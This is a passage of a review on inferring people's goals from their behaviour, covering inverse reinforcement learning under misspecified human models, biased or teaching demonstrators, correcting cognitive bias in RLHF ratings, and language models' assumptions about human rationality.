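Process data might help more than a larger record of choices. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, tested this with 72 people who reasoned aloud before each of 19 choices between gambles based on Kahneman and Tversky's. A language model wrote candidate decision models for each participant as short programs and tried to improve on the best one so far. In one condition it saw only the person's choices, and in the other it also saw the think-aloud transcripts. Xie and colleagues scored the programs on ten choices the language model had not seen.

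With the transcripts, the best program fitted those choices better for about 60 percent of participants, and the average improvement was statistically significant. For 69.4 percent, the best program belonged to a different structural family from the one found without transcripts. For many participants, it changed from a model that directly compares the options' values to one that first combines the gains, losses and probabilities within each option. Some of these changes could be chance, because ten choices per person are few and Xie and colleagues don't report how often the family would change if they repeated the search with the same data. Still, the transcripts gave the search information about how people were choosing that the choices had not supplied.

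A participant's explanation of her choice can count against a decision model without showing which part of her decision process is a mistake. Suppose she takes a certain 3,000 over an 80 percent chance of a larger amount and says, "I couldn't forgive myself if I ended up with nothing." Her remark is evidence against a model in which she merely misjudges the 80 percent chance. But fear of regret could be part of what she wants or an obstacle to getting it. Savage and Allais disagreed in much the same way about whether the common answers to Allais's problem were mistakes. The experimenter could ask the participant which view she takes, but Slovic and Tversky's participants sometimes changed their minds when they heard an argument.

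Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem also applies to transcripts, because speaking is behaviour and a complete policy includes everything the person would say. A brain recording, by contrast, is evidence about the planner itself. It might show that the woman in the café compares the options before she orders, which would rule out a planner that orders cake without considering anything. But to tell whether the activity that increases when she sees the cake is desire or aversion, a researcher would have to compare it with what people usually approach and avoid, and assume that they mostly approach what they want.

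## How far does a wrong model of the person distort the inferred goals?

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that anyone who infers goals from behaviour has to assume something about how people decide. That assumption will usually be somewhat wrong. Suppose a woman values a packet of tea and a packet of coffee equally. She discounts delay hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything that arrives in d days by 1 + k·d, with k = 0.1. Somebody offers her 10 packets of coffee now or 12 packets of tea in three days. The tea is worth about 9.2 packets to her today (12 ÷ 1.3), so she takes the coffee.

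An observer who assumes that she doesn't discount delayed rewards will conclude that a packet of tea is worth at most 0.83 packets of coffee to her. The observer is wrong about the tea whether her impatience is a mistake or part of what she wants. If the observer later chooses for her between 10 packets of coffee and 11 of tea, both available immediately, the observer will pick the coffee, although she would rather have the tea.

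Repeating the offer only makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer. Swapping the goods is more useful. She also takes 10 packets of tea now over 12 of coffee in three days, which would imply that a packet of coffee is worth at most 0.83 packets of tea. This contradicts the first conclusion, so the observer learns that the decision model is wrong, but not whether she dislikes waiting or doubts that the later packets will arrive.

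### Wrong beliefs, missing options and long plans

The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways a wrong model of a person can distort the inferred goals in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum. If a man walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes he knew the opening hours may infer that he wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. A program that infers goals from key-presses might assign a person who keeps forgetting her passwords the goal of repeatedly resetting them.

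Observers can also be wrong about which options a person had. If they think she could have done something that was impossible, they may infer that she strongly wanted to avoid it. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study by Freedman and colleagues, which showed that such errors can make the inferred goals catastrophically wrong.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. Finishing early is slightly better, so a fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never. One program modelled Alice as choosing optimally apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the work, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because heavy noise now best explained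 her behaviour over the nine days. A second program, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

Hyperbolic discounting can make someone postpone a task she cares about. Suppose the work costs Alice 1, its reward of 3 arrives ten days later, and her discount rate k is 0.1. Working today is worth 3 ÷ 2 − 1 = 0.50 to her, and working tomorrow is worth 3 ÷ 2.1 − 1 ÷ 1.1 = 0.52, so each day she puts it off. On the last day, putting it off would leave her with nothing, so she works.

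Checking a model's predictions will not always expose the error. In another of their examples, a person does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model with the right goal but a few small errors about how she pursues it could predict fewer days correctly, and a researcher who chose by predictive accuracy would then pick the model with the wrong goal.

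### Which errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard decision models tolerate. Let R be a person's real reward function, g the way she actually turns rewards into behaviour, and f the decision model that the observer assumes. With unlimited data the observer knows her behaviour, g(R), and looks for a reward function R′ that would produce it under the assumed model:

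f(R′) = g(R)

The decision model is robust to the error if it meets three conditions. Every R′ that solves this equation must be close enough to R, the model must give a close enough answer when there is no error, and it must not rule out any behaviour the person could show. Skalse and Abate use two standards of "close enough". The weaker requires R and R′ to have the same best policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

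They applied the definition to the three decision models most common in inverse reinforcement learning: optimal choice, the Boltzmann rule and maximum causal entropy. In the last of these, a person maximises her reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for being unpredictable. A driver who chooses this way may prefer a junction with many acceptable routes ahead to one with a single, slightly better route.

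| Assumed decision model | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the full ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann rule | Any, if the best actions remain the likeliest and every action has some chance | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong α only |

Assuming optimal choice works badly because the observer treats whatever the person does as best, including her mistakes. The Boltzmann rule does better because it allows for mistakes. Suppose a man likes cake most, then soup, then fruit, but orders them 60, 10 and 30 percent of the time because he often forgets that the café serves soup. An observer who uses the Boltzmann rule will correctly infer that the man likes cake most, but will wrongly rank fruit above soup.

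A wrong β is harmless if the observer has not already fixed the scale, because it multiplies every value by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. If the scale is already fixed in dollars, a wrong β can change the order. For the person who took the gamble 27 times in a hundred, the gamble's inferred value is 40 dollars if β is 0.1 and 30 dollars if β is 0.05. Both values are below the guaranteed 50 dollars, but only the first implies that she would prefer the gamble to a guaranteed 35.

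### A slightly wrong discount factor

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor γ or to wrong beliefs about what each action leads to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed this using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 when two functions rank all policies alike. However small the error in γ or in the beliefs about actions, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the true and inferred reward functions. Skalse and Abate describe that distance as nearly orthogonal, meaning that the two functions have little in common. In 2023 they had presumed that the inferred goals would be nearly right if γ and the beliefs about actions were nearly right.

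The problem arises because value can be moved between the present and the future without changing behaviour. The student in the previous section gives up 2 this year for a job worth 10 next year, so with γ at 0.9 studying is worth 7 to her. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.89 could explain her behaviour by supposing that she values studying itself at 897 and the job at −1,000, since 897 − 890 = 7. At her real discount factor these values give 897 − 900 = −3, so a machine that accepted them would try to stop her studying. If the observer's γ were off by only 0.001, values ten times larger would cause the same error.

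Skalse and Abate also proved that, without restrictions on the possible rewards, a small change in observed behaviour can produce a large change in the inferred goals. This holds for any decision model in which behaviour varies smoothly with rewards, including the Boltzmann rule. Under that rule, someone who orders cake 50.1 percent of the time prefers cake, and someone who orders it 49.9 percent of the time prefers the alternative. An observer with a finite record of choices can easily get this percentage wrong, even with the right decision model. Either person hardly cares which she gets, though. Skalse and Abate's distance does not measure the strength of preferences, so the reversal counts as the largest possible error.

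The theorems show that these methods lack a guarantee, not that they usually go badly wrong. Nobody who knew the student would accept a reward function with an enjoyment of 897 and a dread of 1,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such reward functions in advance may avoid some of the negative results, as long as the observer doesn't rule out the true one. They leave open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting, the bias in the tea example.

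### When the damage stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had already studied a more restricted problem. They assumed that the observer knows the form of the reward function and estimates only some parameters θ, such as the size of a prize. The observer picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable, and has enough information to determine a single θ.

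A nearly correct decision model can still lead an observer to badly misjudge a person's goal. For example, suppose a person can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and a parameter θ describes her goal. She wants low settings when θ is near 0 and high settings when it is near 1. She follows the Boltzmann rule exactly, except that when θ is near 0 she hugely overvalues a very narrow band of settings around 1. If the band is narrow enough, this error makes almost no difference to her overall behaviour. But if the only recorded action falls inside the band, an observer who assumes she always follows the Boltzmann rule will put θ near 1 when it is really near 0.

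Hong and colleagues proved that, for any data set with continuous actions, someone who knows the data can construct a hypothetical person with such a quirk. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur at exactly the recorded actions.

They also found a condition that keeps the error in check. Roughly, as θ increases, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. If a person already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, making chocolate better should never lead her to choose vanilla. Under this condition, called strong log-concavity,

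expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 ÷ c) · D

where D is the average divergence between the assumed and the actual choice probabilities, and c is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to θ. With c at 1, a divergence of 0.02 limits the squared error to 0.04, or a typical error of about 0.2. Cutting the divergence to 0.005 halves the typical error to 0.1. A better decision model therefore gives a better guarantee, although halving the error takes a fourfold improvement.

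The condition can fail in simple situations. In an example from the paper, a walker goes up to reach either of two prizes, one worth θ and the other worth 10 − θ. Going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Skalse and Abate call the condition opaque and object that Hong and colleagues don't establish when to expect it to hold. They also reject squared error as a measure, because two reward functions can have very similar values and still rank policies in opposite orders.

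Hong and colleagues also derived upper bounds on D for particular biases, including short-sightedness, but these can be too loose to be useful. In their grid experiments, a simulated person had five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a correct discount factor of 0.98. If she used 0.97 instead, the bound on D would be 500, about 300 times the divergence between always taking one action and choosing among all five at random.

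Their optimism therefore rests mostly on experiments. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could take a nearby reward of 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal worth 3, and the observer had to infer the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping in an unintended direction, and others were short-sighted. The error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad and the observer infers the pad's position.

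Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the game. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and used its behaviour as the data. As they shifted the assumed decision model from near-optimal play towards the imitation, the inferred position became more accurate. This was a favourable test because every step brought the decision model closer to the process that had generated the data, whereas a researcher trying to improve a theory of human error cannot be sure that each change will do so.

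Hong's and Skalse's results differ mainly because the observers start with different knowledge. An observer who knows everything except the position of a landing pad cannot mistakenly infer that the person has a strong enjoyment of one thing that cancels out a strong dread of another.

### What biased behaviour reveals

One might expect a perfectly rational person to be the easiest to learn from. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person can reveal more, provided the observer knows the bias. They started with the standard equation for planning, in which the value of a state is

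V(state) = the highest, over actions, of the expected [reward + γ · V(next state)]

and changed one part at a time. Replacing "the highest" with a noisy choice gives Boltzmann behaviour. Changing the expected consequences gives optimism or an illusion of control, and lowering γ gives short-sightedness. Their other changes represented loss aversion, hyperbolic discounting, and attention to only the best moment of an experience.

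Chan and colleagues simulated people with these biases because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the observer's answer. In small, randomly generated environments, every bias except the one based on prospect theory had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than it did from a rational person. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the biases, because they picked the best strength of each after seeing the results. Many other strengths made the inference worse.

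Their simulation of a car changing lanes shows the reason most clearly. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars however much she values speed, so her behaviour reveals almost nothing about that preference. A driver who plans only three steps ahead merges if she cares little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake if she cares a lot. The observer began by giving each of four possible goals a probability of 25 percent. After watching the driver, the observer gave the true goal a typical probability of 50 percent if she planned three steps ahead, 44 percent if five, and 25 percent if seven.

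Even plain noise in a person's choices can be informative. A rational person who prefers cake to fruit always orders cake, whether the preference is slight or strong. A person who follows the Boltzmann rule orders fruit more often when the preference for cake is slight, so the frequencies reveal how strong the preference is.

These gains depend on having the right decision model. When the observer treated systematically biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the inferences could be worse than the observer's starting guess. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The observer concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one, which is a worse estimate than the starting guess.

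An approximate account of the bias was often enough to avoid this. In many cases an observer who knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. For short-sightedness, even assuming the wrong kind helped, such as assuming a low γ when the person ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

### People who demonstrate in order to teach

Someone who knows that a machine is learning from her may choose her actions to be informative. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that must learn whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a person who is not trying to teach the robot is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a person who is teaching it always takes the grass to show this. If walking on the grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

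Suppose a robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes ordinary, or literal, behaviour, it should raise that probability to 1 ÷ (1 + ½), or two thirds. If it assumes the person is teaching, it should be certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if she could. But if the person was not teaching and just happened to take the pavement, the robot that assumed teaching may be certain the grass is forbidden when it is allowed.

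Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry is general when the person and the robot share the same objective. From best to worst, with ties possible, the combinations rank as follows:

| The person | The robot assumes | Why this does at least as well as the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | Teaching | The robot responds as well as possible to a teacher |
| Teaches | Literal behaviour | A teacher adapts her actions to this robot |
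| Acts literally | Literal behaviour | The robot responds as well as possible to literal behaviour |
| Acts literally | Teaching | |

Mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person is therefore never worse than the opposite mistake. A test of this ranking used data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 online participants crossed grids with coloured tiles. Each of three colours could be safe or lose the participant 2 points, which made eight possible reward functions. Some participants only had to score points, and others knew that a learner would see their route and earn them a bonus.

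The literal assumption did slightly better even with the participants who were supposed to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. With simulated teachers, the teaching assumption worked better, so the real teachers must have behaved differently from the model. Only 70 percent of the real teachers fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching dropped by about ten percentage points, to 90 percent, which was not enough to explain its poor results with people. Giving the robot a decision model that better predicted the participants' actions didn't help.

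Chan and colleagues' results favour a more detailed decision model, and Milli and Dragan's favour a simpler one. This may be because Chan's simulated people had exactly or nearly the type of bias that the successful observers assumed, whereas many of Milli and Dragan's real teachers did not follow the teaching model. A more detailed model allows stronger conclusions from the same actions, so it does more harm when it is wrong.

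### Limiting the mistakes without modelling them

Some later research tries to learn people's biases from data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no description of the biases, only a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best. The method keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

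Suppose the woman with the tea values a packet of coffee at 1 and a packet of tea at t, and the observer allows each choice to fall short of the best by at most 2. She gives up 12t − 10 when she takes 10 packets of coffee over 12 of tea, so t is at most 1. She gives up 12 − 10t when she takes 10 packets of tea over 12 of coffee, so t is at least 1. The observer can therefore correctly infer from the two biased choices that t is 1, without knowing anything about how she discounts delay.

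Kim and colleagues prove that the set of possible reward functions never grows as demonstrators are added. The set can narrow to the correct reward function even if none of the demonstrators is close to optimal, as long as their behaviour covers enough different situations. They also construct cases in which two standard approaches, maximum entropy and learning from ranked demonstrations, still have a substantial error, while their own method can become as accurate as one likes.

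Someone still has to supply the limits, and it is hard to know how far a person falls short of her goals without knowing those goals. With a limit of 3, the two choices show only that t lies between 0.9 and about 1.08. With a limit of 1, no value of t fits both choices, so the observer can at least tell that the limit is too strict. But an observer who had seen only the first choice would have concluded that t is at most 0.92, and could not have told from the data that this was wrong.

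## Does building human biases into goal inference improve it?

An observer should infer goals better if it replaces Boltzmann noise with a more realistic model of human error. Researchers have tried to build such a model by writing known biases into the decision model, training neural networks to learn biases, and estimating what a person overlooks. They have tested these methods mostly on simulated people.

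### Temptation and false beliefs

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) wrote hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs into a decision model by hand. Their simulated person walks to lunch in a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. She follows the Boltzmann rule, except that she divides utility that arrives after d steps by 1 + k·d. Each restaurant gives her some utility on arrival and some a step later, so a tempting meal can disappoint her afterwards.

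Suppose Alice starts five steps from the café, and a doughnut shop is on her way, three steps from the start. A doughnut is worth 6 on arrival and −4 a step later, while a meal at the café is worth nothing on arrival and 10 a step later. We also set k to 1.

| | Value to Alice at the start | Value to Alice at the doughnut shop's door |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut | 0.70 | 4.00 |
| Café | 1.43 | 2.50 |

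Alice sets out for the café but ends up eating a doughnut. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she doesn't foresee that she will come to rank the doughnut above the café. A sophisticated person with the same tastes foresees this and takes a detour to avoid the doughnut shop. If the detour adds two steps, the café is still worth 1.11 to that person at the start, more than the doughnut.

Their program uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels are, given the person's walk. Each combination also specifies whether the person is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount. From a walk like Alice's, the program infers that she is either naive or choosing very erratically. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, but not by enough to have resisted the doughnut.

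Often several explanations fit the same behaviour. Someone who takes the long way to the café may be avoiding temptation, but if the noodle shop on that route is closed, she may have gone that way hoping for noodles, not knowing it was closed.

In one example, a person eats doughnuts on two walks and takes the longer route to the café on a third. The program gave a 59 percent probability that she prefers the café, although she chose it less often. A version without time inconsistency in its decision model inferred that she prefers doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

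Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54 percent said Alice preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is consistent with an even split, but people who had only counted her choices would have said doughnuts. In another experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that a walker liked the café, and they rated temptation as the best explanation of a later walk like Alice's. Other participants, who had not seen such evidence, more often suggested a false belief or an ordinary preference, such as liking one doughnut branch more than the other. The program also rated those two explanations above temptation.

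The agreement shows that the program interprets these walks much as people do, but it can't show that either interpretation is correct, because the walker was a drawing on a map and had no goals to check. Evans and colleagues say that a priority for later work is to find a better standard than human judgement.

### Learning the biases from behaviour

A hand-written model covers only the biases its designer thought of, and choosing the wrong one can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A machine that assumes hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that he enjoys writing through the night, and might delete his draft so that he can do it again.

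Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and predicts what a person will do. To infer a person's reward function, they hold the trained network fixed and adjust the rewards until its predictions match the person's behaviour.

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out inferring both a person's biases and their goals from behaviour without assumptions. Both methods assume that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. One method also requires tasks in which the person's goals are already known. It trains a network to model the person's planning on 7,000 such tasks, then infers the rewards in 1,000 others. The other method needs no known goals but assumes that people are close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit behaviour in 8,000 tasks.

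The simulated people moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Each person was either unbiased or had one of five biases: naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, and too much or too little confidence that a move would go as intended. Each of these six types came with and without Boltzmann noise, making twelve in all. To score an observer, the researchers had a machine plan perfectly for the rewards the observer inferred, then measured what share of the highest possible true reward the machine earned. The table averages their results separately for people with and without noise.

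| Observer | People without noise | People with noise | All twelve types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choice | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes the Boltzmann rule | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learns from tasks with known goals | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learns from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planning calculation, no biases | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average, but much of the gain has little to do with bias. An observer who assumed that people without noise choose optimally and that the rest follow the Boltzmann rule would average about 86 percent, as much as the method that starts from near-optimal behaviour. The method with known goals did better than that mainly because it scored about 99 percent on the noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom neither fixed assumption reached 78 percent.

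An exact calculation that ignored people's biases did better than any of the networks when people's choices had no noise. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning a bias was much smaller than the loss from planning with an imprecise network. The conclusion doesn't extend to people whose choices were noisy, for whom the exact calculation often failed completely.

They also tried learning without the near-optimal start. The rewards inferred this way earned under 3 percent of the possible reward. Yet when the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, this version predicted behaviour better, getting 72 percent of an unbiased person's moves right, compared with 64 percent for the version with the near-optimal start. As in Steinhardt and Evans's example, choosing the version that predicted better would have meant choosing the one that inferred the rewards less well.

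The simulations did not test the main assumption, because each simulated person had one bias that worked identically in every task. Shah and colleagues think that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. Tasks with known goals would be hard to find. An experimenter can pay people by the point and be fairly sure that they want points, but they may make different errors in a paid game than when choosing a career. Few people will also supply behaviour from thousands of similar tasks.

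### What a driver overlooks

Cognitive science can reduce the amount of data needed by suggesting what form the errors take. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, start from a resource-rational theory of attention. In this theory, a driver forms a simplified picture of the road that contains only some of the objects on it, then plans perfectly as if nothing else were there. The probability that she forms a particular picture rises exponentially with

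(expected reward of the resulting plan) − (number of objects in the picture) + (bias)

The bias represents habits of attention. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look for ice automatically, while someone from southern California may not. For each kind of object, a weight λ measures how strongly the driver tends to notice it (λ above 0) or overlook it (λ below 0).

Some of these weights are much easier to infer than others. Suppose a driver would lose 10 points by overlooking a traffic cone and 80 by overlooking a parked car. Noticing the cone adds 10 − 1 + λ to the score of her picture. With λ at −20 the total is −11, so she almost always overlooks the cone, and with λ at 20 she almost always notices it. For the parked car, the totals are 59 and 99, so she notices it either way and her driving doesn't show which weight she has.

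Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, each making 125 journeys on simple grids, and tried to recover three weights per driver. They recovered the weights for ice and cones well and those for parked cars less accurately. They then used a realistic simulator, with ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, to estimate weights for three other habits in 215 simulated drivers. These habits concerned the relative motion of nearby vehicles. About 12 minutes of driving per driver was enough to recover the weights reliably. The surrounding vehicles followed paths that real people had driven, but the drivers under study were programs built on the same theory of attention that the method assumes.

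This work infers biases rather than goals, because the researchers supplied the reward function, but it shows how inference can go wrong when the observer's model leaves out attention. In one scene, a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice drove over two icy patches about equally often. Banerjee and colleagues gave a standard IRL method most of the true rewards and let it account for the driver's behaviour by adding a bonus for driving on ice, changing the discount factor, or assuming more noise. Under the best fit, the simulated driver still drove mostly over one patch and sometimes missed the destination. Even if the fit had been good, a car using the inferred rewards would have steered its owner onto ice as if she preferred it.

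Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring goals and attention together to future work. This will be harder, because a driver who crosses the ice may not have seen it or may not mind the risk. Records of where she was looking could help distinguish these explanations.

### Practising with copies of oneself

A machine can also fail people when its model of their goals is exactly right. In self-play, a program learns a task by practising with copies of itself. Banerjee and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues in which programs trained this way performed poorly with people, especially in cooperative tasks, and did worse than programs trained with data about people.

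Cooperating with people is harder for a program than competing against them. Two copies of a program that have to pass each other in a corridor can learn always to keep left, and they will never collide. If the program then meets people who keep right half the time, it will be blocked in half the encounters, even though they share its goal of getting past. In a game such as chess, by contrast, an opponent who departs from the best move usually makes the program's task easier.

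The program in the corridor can't predict which side people will keep to, and theory about the shared goal can't settle this, because left and right are equally good. Practice with varied simulated partners might make the program more flexible without human data, but training in a population of other learning programs was among the methods that worked poorly with people, so that kind of variety was evidently not enough.

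### Correcting the ratings that train language models

Developers of language models use goal inference on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers, and a reward model learns a score for each answer that would explain their choices. The usual assumption is again the Boltzmann rule, normally with the same β for every comparison, which treats all mistakes as random. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a problem by Tversky and Kahneman. People read that Linda is a bright philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most then judge her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

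If three raters in four prefer the wrong answer, the best-fitting score for that answer at β = 1 is about 1.1 (ln 3) higher than the score for the right one. A lower β makes the gap larger and a higher β makes it smaller, but no positive β reverses it.

Horter and colleagues therefore set β separately for each rating. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

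β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k·(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k determines how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with D at 0.8 gets a β of about 0.05, and one with D at 0.2 gets about 0.95. If the three wrong choices about Linda get 0.05 and the correct one gets 0.95, the right answer now scores about 2.5 higher. The judge assesses the choice, not the question, so a rater who avoids a common trap keeps her full influence.

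They tested the method on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, with three simulated biased ratings for every correct one. A language model trained with the adjusted β answered 67.6 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 42.4 percent before the training. With β set at random or fixed at any of several values, it scored below 2 percent. Training on equal numbers of biased and correct ratings raised the new method's score to 82.7 percent. On a second set, with only 21 test questions, the new method clearly beat a fixed β, but its advantage over the untrained model could have been due to chance.

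The improvement depended heavily on the judge. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised in more than 85 percent of cases, accuracy was over 80 points higher than with a fixed β. For the four on which it was close to chance, the gain was at most one point. It is unclear how much the ratings contributed, because each pair had a correct answer and a biased one, so a judge that identifies the biased answer has nearly solved the problem without the rater. The reported comparisons were with the untrained model and with fixed or random values of β, so they don't show whether the judge's judgements alone would have done as well.

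All the ratings were simulated, and the designers could say which answer to each question was less biased. Raters of real answers often express tastes. If someone prefers the more cautious of two pieces of investment advice, a judge could discount the choice as loss aversion or accept that the person wants to be safe. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational. That research establishes what people do, but researchers still dispute whether the common answers to Allais's problem are mistakes, and this method would leave that decision to the judge.

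### What people and language models assume about others

A language model that judges people's choices has assumptions about how people choose. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked five models from 2024 to predict choices in 9,831 problems from the large online dataset of lotteries. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

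Further training can correct this, as it did for the versions of GPT-4o and Llama trained on human choices. Newer models may also differ. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced language models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs. Those results concern how the models themselves choose, which may not match how they predict people will choose.

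Liu and colleagues also tested inference from choices to preferences, using a 2017 experiment by Jern and colleagues. Participants saw 47 decisions in which somebody had picked one bundle of sweets over others, and ranked the decisions by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet, X. Suppose each sweet's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and people always take the best one. Someone who picks X over A then values X at 2/3 on average, and someone who picks it over both A and B, offered as separate options, values it at 3/4, so the second choice is stronger evidence of liking X.

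For sweets, people's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of rational models of this kind, which also allowed for noise. For electric shocks, the correlation fell to between 0.90 and 0.93. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models have learned the human assumption that others act rationally, even though people often don't.

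According to *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, children understand by about 18 months that other people can like different things, and before they start school they can infer preferences from statistical evidence. For example, someone who takes three frogs in a row from a box of mostly ducks and a few frogs probably wants frogs, but the same choice would mean little if the box held only frogs. Adults also don't assume that others share their tastes. In the brain-imaging study *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, participants learned about a task by watching others whose preferences could differ from theirs, and activity in part of the frontal cortex tracked the value of each action to the person they were watching.

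Observers can also infer people's motives from a single decision. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, people saw one choice by a game show contestant, who could either cooperate with another player or try to take all the money. They inferred that a contestant who cooperated cared less about money and more about not ending up ahead of the other player. A program that used a decision model to work backwards from choices to motives made very similar inferences.

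Human observers use process data as well. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues, 2024) reports that people can judge how much someone cares about sharing from how quickly that person decides. Someone who agrees to an even split at once probably favours it more strongly than someone who agrees after ten seconds. An IRL program that is given only the choices would treat these two people alike.

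People may assume that others choose well until they see behaviour that a sensible person with accurate beliefs would be unlikely to produce. This could explain why Jern's observers seem to contradict the participants who explained Alice's walk by temptation. Alice's route makes little sense unless she made an error, but nothing in a choice between bundles of sweets suggests one. If so, people would miss any bias that leads to a sensible-looking choice, such as the bias of the woman who takes coffee now over tea in three days.

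There is some direct evidence that people overestimate how rational others are. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, in which participants predicted that others would be less averse to risk, or less attracted to it, than they really were. A program that copies human observers' judgments, or is checked against them, could therefore match those judgments almost perfectly and still be wrong about the person being observed.
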